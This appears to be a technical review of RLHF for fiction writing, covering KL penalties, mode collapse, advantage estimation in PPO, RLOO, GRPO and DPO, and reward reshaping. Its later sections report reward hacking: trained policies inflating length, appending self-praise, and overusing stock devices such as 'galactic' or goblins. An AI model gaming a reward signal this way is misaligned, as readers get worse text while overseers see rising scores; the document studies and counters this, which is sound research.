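Two particular stories rarely start out equally likely. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled two answers to each prompt and found that the starting model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, perhaps because the answers differed in length. Multiplying the other answer's relative odds by 400 might not make it the more likely one. The same factor matters more for kinds of stories. Suppose the starting model ends one story in 100 with a twist, and those stories each score 0.3 higher than the rest. At β = 0.05, the fully trained policy would end about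 80% of its stories with a twist.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard RLHF can amplify a majority's preference by several orders of magnitude when groups of readers disagree. Xiao and colleagues show that the policy's choices match the readers' split only if β is 1 and the reference policy assigns all the texts equal probability. With no KL penalty (β = 0), a 51–49 split is enough for the policy to write only the majority's favourite, even if the reward model is perfect. Stopping training early reduces the effect but doesn't change the optimal policy.

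Matching the readers' split isn't always desirable, though. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should not repeat it half the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that whether the trained policy is less varied than people's responses depends on the rewards, the reference policy and those responses.

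In fiction, the answer depends on how many stories each reader sees. If 57% of readers prefer farce to elegy and each reads one story, a policy that writes only farces gives 57% of readers what they prefer. A policy that writes farces 57% of the time and elegies the rest of the time does so for only 51% on average (0.57² + 0.43²). But if readers come back for more stories, the farce-only policy never gives the 43% who prefer elegies what they want. A reward model that scores one story at a time does not measure this loss of variety.

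*Diverse Preference Learning* traces the amplification to the KL penalty, which favours both variety and texts that are likely under the reference policy. The paper proposes weighting these two preferences separately. If the weight on variety is α, the target becomes proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × e^(r/α). With α = 1, a score gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by only 1.35, whatever β is.

The reference policy keeps the text readable, but a small β/α also weakens its influence. Xiao and colleagues tested the extreme case, which rewards variety and ignores the reference policy. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text's words are) was 2,344, compared with 7 for standard training. They then applied the variety term only to texts to which the reference policy assigned a reasonably high probability. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences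 and the reward model's by 29% and 41% for the two models they tested.

The reference policy causes a different kind of sameness. Two texts with equal scores keep the relative probability they had under the reference policy. So if readers like a style as much as the usual one, but the starting model uses it 1% of the time, it will remain rare. GX-Chen and colleagues note that lowering β doesn't help. Their method raises the scores of good texts that have low probability under the reference policy, so that all good texts end up about equally probable.

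The formula for π* depends on the scores only through r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If longer training doubles the gaps between a reward model's scores, through the growth described in the previous section, β must also double to keep the same target. Noisy labels shrink the gaps, so they call for a smaller β. A value of β that worked with one reward model can therefore be much too small or too large for another.

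### What each algorithm does with a score

Most of these algorithms compute an advantage for each sampled text, which is its score minus a baseline. Training makes texts with a positive advantage more probable and texts with a negative advantage less probable. Without a baseline, a reward model that gives every story a positive score would raise the probability of every story the policy sampled. Averaged over enough samples, the updates would still favor the higher-scoring stories, but learning would be slow and erratic.

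A reward model can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for one prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this constant doesn't change the best policy, but it can add noise during training if the baseline is poor.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come at each token of a story. The reward model's score comes at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. If the critic predicted 1.2 halfway through a story and the story ends up with 2.0 after penalties, the tokens from that point on get an advantage of roughly 0.8. The critic's input includes the prompt, so if the reward model scores all war stories two points higher, the critic can learn to predict those two points, and they cancel out of the advantage. Until it has learned this, the offset distorts the updates.

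PPO also limits how far one batch of stories can change the policy. Lambert explains that PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the story. With the common limit of 20%, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10 stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.12.

REINFORCE has no critic, and its baseline can be as simple as the average score in the batch. If the batch contains different prompts, subtracting this average doesn't remove each prompt's offset from the scores. Suppose two war stories score 5.2 and 5.0, and two stories about a divorce score 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 2.8, so the update makes both war stories more probable and both divorce stories less probable, including the better one.

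REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several texts for each prompt and compares each text's score with a baseline, the average score of the others. For both the war and divorce prompts, the better story gets an advantage of 0.2 and the weaker one −0.2, because the prompt's offset cancels exactly. Leaving a text's own score out of its baseline keeps the estimated update correct on average.

**GRPO.** Group Relative Policy Optimization also samples a group of texts for each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

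advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Like RLOO, it needs no critic, which saves memory, and it gives every token in a story the same advantage.

Standard GRPO averages the loss over each story's tokens before it averages over stories. A token in a 400-token story therefore gets four times the weight of a token in a 1,600-token story with the same advantage. When both stories are bad, training discourages each token in the long one less. As alternatives, Lambert describes weighting all tokens equally or dividing every story's total loss by the same fixed length.

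The simplest option, **best-of-n**, is to leave the policy unchanged and keep the highest-scoring of n sampled texts. A lead of 0.003 then counts as much as a lead of 3. This also amplifies small majorities. In the twist-ending example, the best of 64 stories would have a twist 47% of the time, which is how often at least one of the 64 has one. Each story the reader sees takes 64 times as much compute to generate, unless the developer then trains the policy on the selected stories.

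**DPO.** Direct preference optimisation starts by solving the formula for π* for the score:

r(x, y) = β ln [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a set of scores. Rafailov and colleagues put these implied scores into the pairwise loss. Both texts in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels, which leaves

loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β ln [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

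This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy in place of the reward model. The policy starts out equal to the reference policy, so both implied scores are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. The gradient weight works as it does for a reward model. In experiments without this weight, the policy could degenerate.

DPO needs no sampling during training, but its implied scores can grow without limit, as a reward model's can. With one label per pair, the probability of the rejected text then falls towards zero relative to that of the chosen text, whatever β is. Standard DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, so readers never judge the stories that the policy learns to write.

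The evidence on which approach works better is mixed. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and dialogue. But Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which DPO did worse than training with a reward model.

The methods respond differently to changes in the scores:

| Method | Effect of adding 5 to every score for one prompt | Effect of doubling every score |
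|---|---|---|
| PPO | noise until the critic adapts | same target as halving β |
| REINFORCE, batch average | noise | same target as halving β |
| RLOO | none | same target as halving β |
| GRPO | none | none |
| Best-of-n | none | none |

Doubling every reward score doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also doubles. This division removes differences in scale between reward models, but it also discards the absolute size of the gaps between scores.

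### How GRPO treats near-ties

Suppose the policy writes four stories for each of two prompts. In the first group, the best and worst scores are 1.1 apart, so the reward model predicts that 75% of readers would prefer the best story to the worst. In the second group, the gap is 0.05 and the prediction is 51%.

| Group | Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear differences | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
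| | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | 1.0 | −0.93 | −1.67 |
| Near-ties | 1.72 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| | 1.71 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 1.67 | −0.04 | −1.60 |

The standard deviation is 0.418 in the first group and 0.019 in the second. Dividing by it makes the second group's advantages as large as the first's, although readers would hardly notice any difference in quality within that group. A reward model trained on a slightly different sample of readers could easily reverse that group's ranking. The policy would then learn from the reward model's errors as strongly as from real differences.

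The division also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because GRPO usually adds the penalty separately, without rescaling it. Dividing the scores by the standard deviation has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by it. If β is 0.05, it acts like 0.02 for the first group and 0.001 for the second. As the policy settles on one kind of story, its scores will usually move closer together, which weakens the penalty further.

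In a group of two texts with different scores, the advantages are always 1 and −1. Liang, Li and colleagues give an example in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* where a request asked for 66 words. A general-purpose reward model scored a 688-word answer 0.37 and a 58-word answer 0.22, but humans rated them 1 and 4 out of 5. If these were the only two answers in the group, GRPO would push as hard towards the long one as if it had outscored the short one by 10 points.

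An unusually low score causes the opposite problem. Developers often give a fixed penalty to stories cut off by the length limit, because a reward model's scores for unfinished texts are unpredictable. If the worst story in the first group gets −10 instead of 1.0, the other three get advantages of 0.61, 0.57 and 0.55, and the policy learns almost nothing about which of them is best.

One remedy for near-ties is to drop groups whose scores are too close together. A developer could require a gap of at least 0.2 between the best and worst stories, which corresponds to a 55–45 split. But generating stories takes a lot of compute, and dropping a group wastes the compute used to generate it. More groups will fall below the threshold as the policy becomes more consistent. The threshold also has to change whenever the scale of the scores does.

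Another remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert describes this variant, called Dr. GRPO, and shows that its advantages are the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor. The near-ties then produce updates about 22 times smaller than the clear differences do. But the scale of the scores matters again, so a few prompts with very wide gaps can dominate a batch. Lambert also notes that in tasks with right and wrong answers, removing the division gives less weight to hard questions that the policy rarely gets right. The equivalent in fiction would be a prompt for which nearly every story is equally weak and one is slightly better.

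A compromise is to subtract each group's mean, then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch contains only these two groups, the best story gets 1.35 in the first and 0.07 in the second. The overall scale of the scores no longer matters, but a clear preference still counts for more than a near-tie.

### Reshaping the score

Developers can also change the scores before the algorithm uses them. Whitening subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both usually computed from a batch or kept as running averages. Clipping replaces scores outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Curved functions such as the sigmoid shrink some gaps between scores more than others.

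Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one such function from a definition of the goal. They call a text good if a reader would prefer it to a reference text for the same prompt, and they want the policy to favour texts in proportion to their chance of being good (for β = 1). The exact solution then requires the reward to be the logarithm of that chance:

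new reward = ln σ( r(x, y) − r(x, reference text) )

In their example, one text has a 99% chance of beating the reference text and another has a 99.9% chance. Readers would probably see little difference between the two, but with β = 1, the raw scores multiply the second text's probability relative to the first by 10. The new reward multiplies it by 1.01. At β = 0.05, the two factors would be about 10²⁰ and 1.2.

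Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm and use the sigmoid itself, so the reward is the predicted probability that a reader prefers the new text to the reference text. The table gives the factor by which each version multiplies the odds of a text that scores 0.3 above another, with β = 0.05:

| Score of the weaker text | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
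|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below the reference text | 403 | 290 | 1.4 |
| Equal to the reference text | 403 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 3 above the reference text | 403 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid reduce the incentive to improve stories that are already good. The log-sigmoid keeps a strong incentive to improve bad stories, but the sigmoid is nearly flat for those too.

Subtracting the reference score is essential because a curved function is sensitive to the prompt's arbitrary offset. If every war story scored 5 points too high, all of them would fall on the flat part of the curve. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal as the reference text. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores. A percentile is more natural for fiction, which has no stock answer good enough to use. Fu and colleagues also used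 answers from the starting model as references, and reported that one per prompt is enough.

Developers can also use the log-sigmoid to combine reward models. Suppose one text has a 90% chance of being good by each of two standards, and another has 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second text's strength on one standard offsets its weakness on the other. Summing the log-sigmoid rewards instead, with β = 1, makes training favour the balanced text by a factor of 1.8. A developer with separate reward models for lay and expert readers could use this to look for stories that satisfy both groups. The derivation assumes that the two judgments are independent once the text is known.

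Fu and colleagues compared several kinds of reshaping by training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one epoch. An AI judge compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length. The starting model's responses had an average length of 899.

| Reshaping | Win rate against the starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2,008 |
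| Whitening with a running mean | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of a running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid relative to reference texts | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The first three policies collapsed, and their scores kept rising as quality fell. Whitening only shifts and rescales the scores, so it works much like a change in β. Clipping probably failed because the upper limit moves with the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores. A fixed upper limit helped in a separate test.

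These results show how badly PPO can fail without reshaping, but they don't establish that the sigmoid is always necessary. The experiments used a very small β of 0.005, and raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 in another run also improved the win rate. Reshaping had only a limited effect on the best policy saved during training. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the developer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. Another base model, Qwen3-4B, never collapsed, and reshaping made less difference there.

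The benefit was also smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because extreme rewards mainly harm PPO's critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Another likely reason is that GRPO's division undoes much of the reshaping. Liang and colleagues put raw reward-model scores through a sigmoid before using GRPO. Doing the same to the first group of stories above changes the advantages from 0.96, 0.48, 0.24 and −1.67 to 0.85, 0.52, 0.33 and −1.70. In the group of near-ties, they hardly change. A developer who wants the reshaped gaps to matter can therefore use RLOO or drop the division.

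### Why a reward needs spread

A reward model can rank stories perfectly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is the variance of the scores for texts that the current policy writes for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such texts. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance.

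They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The same limit applies to gains in true quality, not only to gains in the reward model's scores. When all the likely texts score about the same, changing their probabilities barely changes the average score, so the gradient is close to zero. The gradient also can't grow quickly early in training, because its rate of change is small too.

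For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each text, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably raise true quality arbitrarily slowly, while training with a very inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one good text a much higher score than everything else, which is enough for the policy to improve. This is an extreme case, and the theorem doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

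The experiments used an existing reward model as the "true" reward. Razin and colleagues trained five Bradley-Terry models on its labels, with different shares of pairs written by the policy itself. They also compressed the true reward so that it kept every ranking but separated the texts less. All the rewards were on a common scale, since multiplying the scores by 10 would multiply the variance by 100. The table leaves out two of the trained models:

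| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's texts | Accuracy on other models' texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's texts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's texts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' texts | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each reward, using RLOO. True quality rose much more slowly with the compressed reward than with the less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models raised it more than the true reward did. The gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own texts. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. These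 correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the trained reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could start to fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the best policies. The most effective reward model also depended on the starting policy, because a reward model can separate one policy's texts well and another's poorly. The researchers prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, which doesn't use gradients.

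Low variance is a plausible problem in fiction. A policy's stories for one prompt often share a voice and structure, and a reward model trained on forum stories by many different people may give them all nearly the same score. GRPO's division would make the updates larger, but would also enlarge the reward model's errors by the same factor. A better solution is to train the reward model on comparisons between the policy's own stories. In the experiment, replacing other models' texts with the policy's own doubled the variance and raised accuracy on the policy's texts by 7 points, but lowered accuracy on other models' texts by 13.

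## How trained writers exploit the scores

Every reward model overrates some texts, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to write more like them. The reward model's score then keeps rising while independently measured quality stalls or falls. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking.

### How a rising score can hide a decline

Quality would still rise if random error were the only flaw in the scores. Suppose each score is a text's true quality plus a random error, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that half of any rise in the score is then real improvement. The other half comes from picking texts whose errors happen to raise their scores.

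Quality falls when the policy starts writing texts unlike those the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may score longer answers higher at any length. A policy trained to raise that score will then make its answers longer than is useful.

Measuring the decline required far more judgments than the researchers could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

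Two formulas fitted the gold model's scores. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

- best-of-n: gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α reflects how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses all its gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and loses all its gain at about 2.7 times that distance.

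The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started out better but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Later work has mostly confirmed this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes how the reward typically keeps climbing in real training runs while outside evaluations peak and then decline. But a run can end before those evaluations peak, which may be why one of Fu and colleagues' base models never collapsed.

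Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence for fiction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on LitBench's prompts, using a Bradley-Terry model trained on LitBench as the reward. At intervals, the policy wrote 96 stories for a separate benchmark, and the language model GLM 5.2 scored them on 22 criteria. The benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the last step, while the reward model's score kept rising.

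### Length and self-praise

The most familiar exploit is writing longer texts. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on a writing reward model alone, and its average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens. The policy wrote a very long message even when the task was to write a concise one from a chief executive.

Balancing the training pairs by length doesn't reliably stop a trained writer from exploiting length. Fein and colleagues balanced LitBench's pairs, but GLM 5.2 flagged excessive length as an exploit by step 25 of a run that used the LitBench reward model. One possible reason is that the filter balanced lengths only within the range of the forum's stories, so the reward model's response to longer stories is untested.

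Some policies also add praise or justification of their own work after the text, though these additions are of no use to a reader who wanted a story. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), such additions made up more than a fifth of the average response from a policy trained with a scalar reward model.

### Stock devices and phrases

In Baldo and colleagues' experiment, almost all of the stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training on the reward model alone, whatever the prompt. Training also changed the unscored reasoning that the policy wrote before each story. The share of this reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1% to 59%.

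In a second run, GLM 5.2 regularly read samples of the policy's stories and named the flaws that it found in the high-scoring ones. It listed 15 in all, including:

- circular dialogue that sounds profound
- stakes that grow to a cosmic scale
- sentimental epilogues that go on too long
- a line from the prompt repeated as a refrain
- opponents or sceptics who change their minds at once
- a final twist that reveals hidden heroism.

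Some of these look like exaggerations of things that forum readers enjoy. Fein and colleagues found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, and a reward model that has learned to score twists highly may keep doing so even when every story has the same one.

The same thing has happened in a commercial product. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The company traced this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI doesn't describe the reward as a Bradley-Terry model, but any learned score could have this flaw.

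The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality, so the behavior had spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. Some of the model's outputs then became training examples for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so it needed an explicit instruction about goblins.

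A single goblin or space battle is not a flaw, so a reader can notice the problem only by comparing many texts.

### Less variety between stories

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured how varied the answers of Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models, were at each training stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and calculated the effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all 16 mean the same and 16 if they have nothing in common. For prompts from r/WritingPrompts, this number was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for two fully trained versions. But word choice became more varied, so the trained models were telling similar stories in different words.

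The trained models' stories were still better individually. GPT-4.1-mini preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

Trained models' prose is also easier to predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, collected very short stories from each training stage of two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used each family's base model to measure surprise, the average negative log-probability per token, in the other family's stories. After the final training stage, surprise was 7.7% lower for OLMo-2's stories and 24.0% lower for Zephyr's.

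*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared 28 models with professional authors. Each model received the beginning of a published story and continued it. The author's next sentence was typically two to four times as surprising to the model as its own continuation. A model's own text is easy for it to predict, which must account for part of this gap, but measures designed to correct for that effect also showed a gap in the same direction. The gap was wider for models trained to follow instructions or to reason than for their base versions.

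### What accurate scores would not prevent

A policy can lose variety even when every score is correct, because a small KL penalty turns a slight majority into near-certainty, as the previous section showed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this loss using a reward that can't be mistaken, because it only marks each output as valid or invalid. In tests with eight random base models, nearly all outputs became valid, but variety collapsed every time. Other policies of the same simple type could have stayed much closer to the full range of valid outputs.

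The way training reaches its target can narrow the policy further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximising average reward. Suppose a policy writes story A 30% of the time, story B 10% of the time and bad stories otherwise. A and B both earn a reward of 1 and the bad stories earn 0, so the average reward is 0.4. If the policy has a separate parameter for each story, the gradient for each one is its probability multiplied by its advantage. This gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B, so A's lead over B grows even though the two are equally good.

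Much of the loss also happens before any preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same kinds of training on different data:

| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's (average of 15 tasks) | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
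| From preference training (DPO) | −4% | −23% |
| From reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left | 38% | 34% |

Two related models wrote all the examples for Think, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct kept more variety at that stage and then lost more of it to DPO. This may explain why an earlier study of story generation, which the paper cites, found the steepest drop in variety at DPO. Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no reward for fiction, kept nearly all of their variety in stories but wrote no better than the base model.

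Nik Khah and Bahreini likewise found that nearly all of the fall in surprise came from supervised fine-tuning. They also tested whether training makes a model prefer predictable stories when it acts as a judge, and found little effect. The estimated preference for the more predictable story never grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data could not rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length. These judges were language models prompted for a verdict, and a reward model trained directly on readers' choices could behave differently.

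A fall in quality is better evidence against the reward model. If the scores were correct, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective could not have a lower average quality than the reference policy, because copying the reference policy would then score higher on that objective. The decline in Baldo and colleagues' benchmark score therefore points to errors in the LitBench model's scores. "Galactic" probably spread both because the reward model overrates space stories and because the objective amplifies that advantage until the policy writes almost nothing else.

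### Countermeasures during training

**A stronger KL penalty** keeps the policy closer to texts that the reward model can score accurately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, policies that had moved the same distance from their starting point had the same quality, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

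The penalty also applies equally to good and bad changes. Suppose one in 100 of the reference policy's stories contains "galactic". Making every story contain it, while changing nothing else, adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence. With a weight of 0.05, the penalty is only 0.23 points, so the change increases the training objective if the reward model overrates such stories by more than that. A weight large enough to prevent this would equally discourage a good technique that is just as rare.

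**Length control** stops a policy from raising its score by writing more, but the policy can still exploit the reward model's other errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a length correction and found that it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In fiction, length control also penalises stories that need to be long.

**Ensembles** combine the scores of several reward models, for instance by averaging them. Averaging works well when the models' errors are independent. In the earlier example, where quality and error vary equally, averaging five such models raises the share of any score improvement that is real from one half to five sixths. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all five models share, and models trained on votes from the same forum will probably overrate many of the same devices. Baldo and colleagues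 cite a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

**Retraining the reward model** on the policy's new texts addresses the cause more directly. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training that covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model. The extended formula predicts that final quality will be higher by β × d × ln k than with a single reward model. At the distance where a single model would have lost the whole gain, retraining once, halfway there, would leave a gain about 1.9 times as large as the single model's peak. This prediction assumes that every new reward model is as good on the new texts as the first was on the old ones.

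Baldo and colleagues' test of retraining, which used a policy for mental health counselling rather than fiction, was less encouraging. They supplemented the reward model's original 30,000 pairs with about 15,000 built to discourage the exploits they had found. Training against the new reward model again raised the score while quality peaked and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. However, no person had judged the added pairs. The chosen reply in each pair was one that the old reward model scored highly and that had none of the listed flaws. The result shows that patching known exploits isn't enough, but retraining on fresh human judgments might still work.

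**Evolving penalties**, Baldo and colleagues' own method, corrects the reward model's scores without changing the model. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent texts with their scores and can add to a list one new flaw that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller language model then checks every text for each flaw on the list and subtracts 0.5 points for each one it finds. A flaw is removed from the list when it stops appearing.

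With these penalties, the story benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with 58.9 and 54.8 without them. But the reward model scored the unpenalised policy higher, with an average of 12.19 over the last 50 steps against 10.93 for the penalised one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means 78% of readers would prefer the unpenalised policy's stories.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the stories, so the policy may partly have learned to suit GLM 5.2. In the counselling task, two other judges confirmed the improvement, but the paper reports no such check for fiction. The penalties can also rule out legitimate techniques. One of the 15 penalizes stories in which the world is a metaphor for human emotion, a common technique in literature.

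**Diversity terms** change the objective so that several good texts can remain probable. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its probability, which would remove A's advantage over B in the example above. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports that its adjustment to the rewards increased variety without reducing quality, including on tasks without checkable answers. Neither method corrects the scores. If the reward model overrates space stories, the policy will write a wider variety of space stories. The policy also can't learn from kinds of story it no longer writes, so variety lost in supervised fine-tuning may be hard to recover. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using examples from many models at that stage.

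### RLMR: a separate check for hard constraints

Many writing requests include requirements that have little to do with taste, such as a word limit or a required opening sentence. A writing reward model often misses them. Liao and colleagues give the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and have no more than 15 words. The reward model gave 9.0 to a slogan that broke these rules and 8.9 to one that followed them.

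Their method, published in August 2025, uses two models. The first is a Bradley-Terry writing reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs. The second is a general-purpose language model that turns the request into a checklist and passes a text only if it meets every item.

A simple way to combine the two verdicts is to average them with fixed weights. But then a well-written text that breaks a rule can still score above its group's average, especially if most of the group breaks rules too, and GRPO will make it more probable. RLMR instead calculates a new penalty for each group, just large enough to push every text that breaks a rule below the average:

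penalty = [n × (v + γ) − S] / (n − k)

Here n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that break a rule, v is the highest score among those k texts, S is the sum of all the original scores, and γ is how far below the average the rule-breaking texts must end up.

In the paper's example, three texts have a total score of 19. One of them scores 8 but breaks a rule, and γ is 1. The penalty is (3 × (8 + 1) − 19) / 2 = 4, which lowers that text's score to 4 and the group's average from 6.3 to 5. The text's score is now exactly one point below the average, so its advantage is negative. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can't change the sign.

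The lower average also gives a positive advantage to a dull text that follows the rules and scores 5.5, which would have had a negative advantage without the penalty. If every text in a group breaks a rule, the formula divides by zero. RLMR discards such groups, along with those in which all the scores are very high or very low, and samples new prompts instead.

Liao and colleagues trained four models on 8,739 requests. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

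| Training | WritingBench (quality) | WriteEval (wins) | ComplexBench (constraints) | IFEval (constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

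Claude 4 Sonnet scored WritingBench. For WriteEval, Claude 4 Opus compared each text with a reference, which human experts had chosen as the best of six leading models' answers. That is a high standard and explains the low percentages. (The paper's text gives the second WritingBench score as 6.35, not 7.05.)

Training on the writing reward alone improved quality but made the model worse at following instructions, and training on the constraint check alone made the writing worse. RLMR improved both quality and instruction following. Results from the version that kept all groups suggest that most of the gain in following constraints came from the penalty and much of the gain in quality came from discarding uninformative groups. On the other three models, RLMR beat the simple average in 11 of 12 comparisons.

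People also compared the models' outputs on 200 WriteEval requests. They preferred RLMR's output to the writing-reward-only model's in 45.5% of cases, and to the output of the model trained on the average in 33.5%. The rest were ties or losses. The abstract gives a 72.75% win rate in expert comparisons, which matches neither figure.

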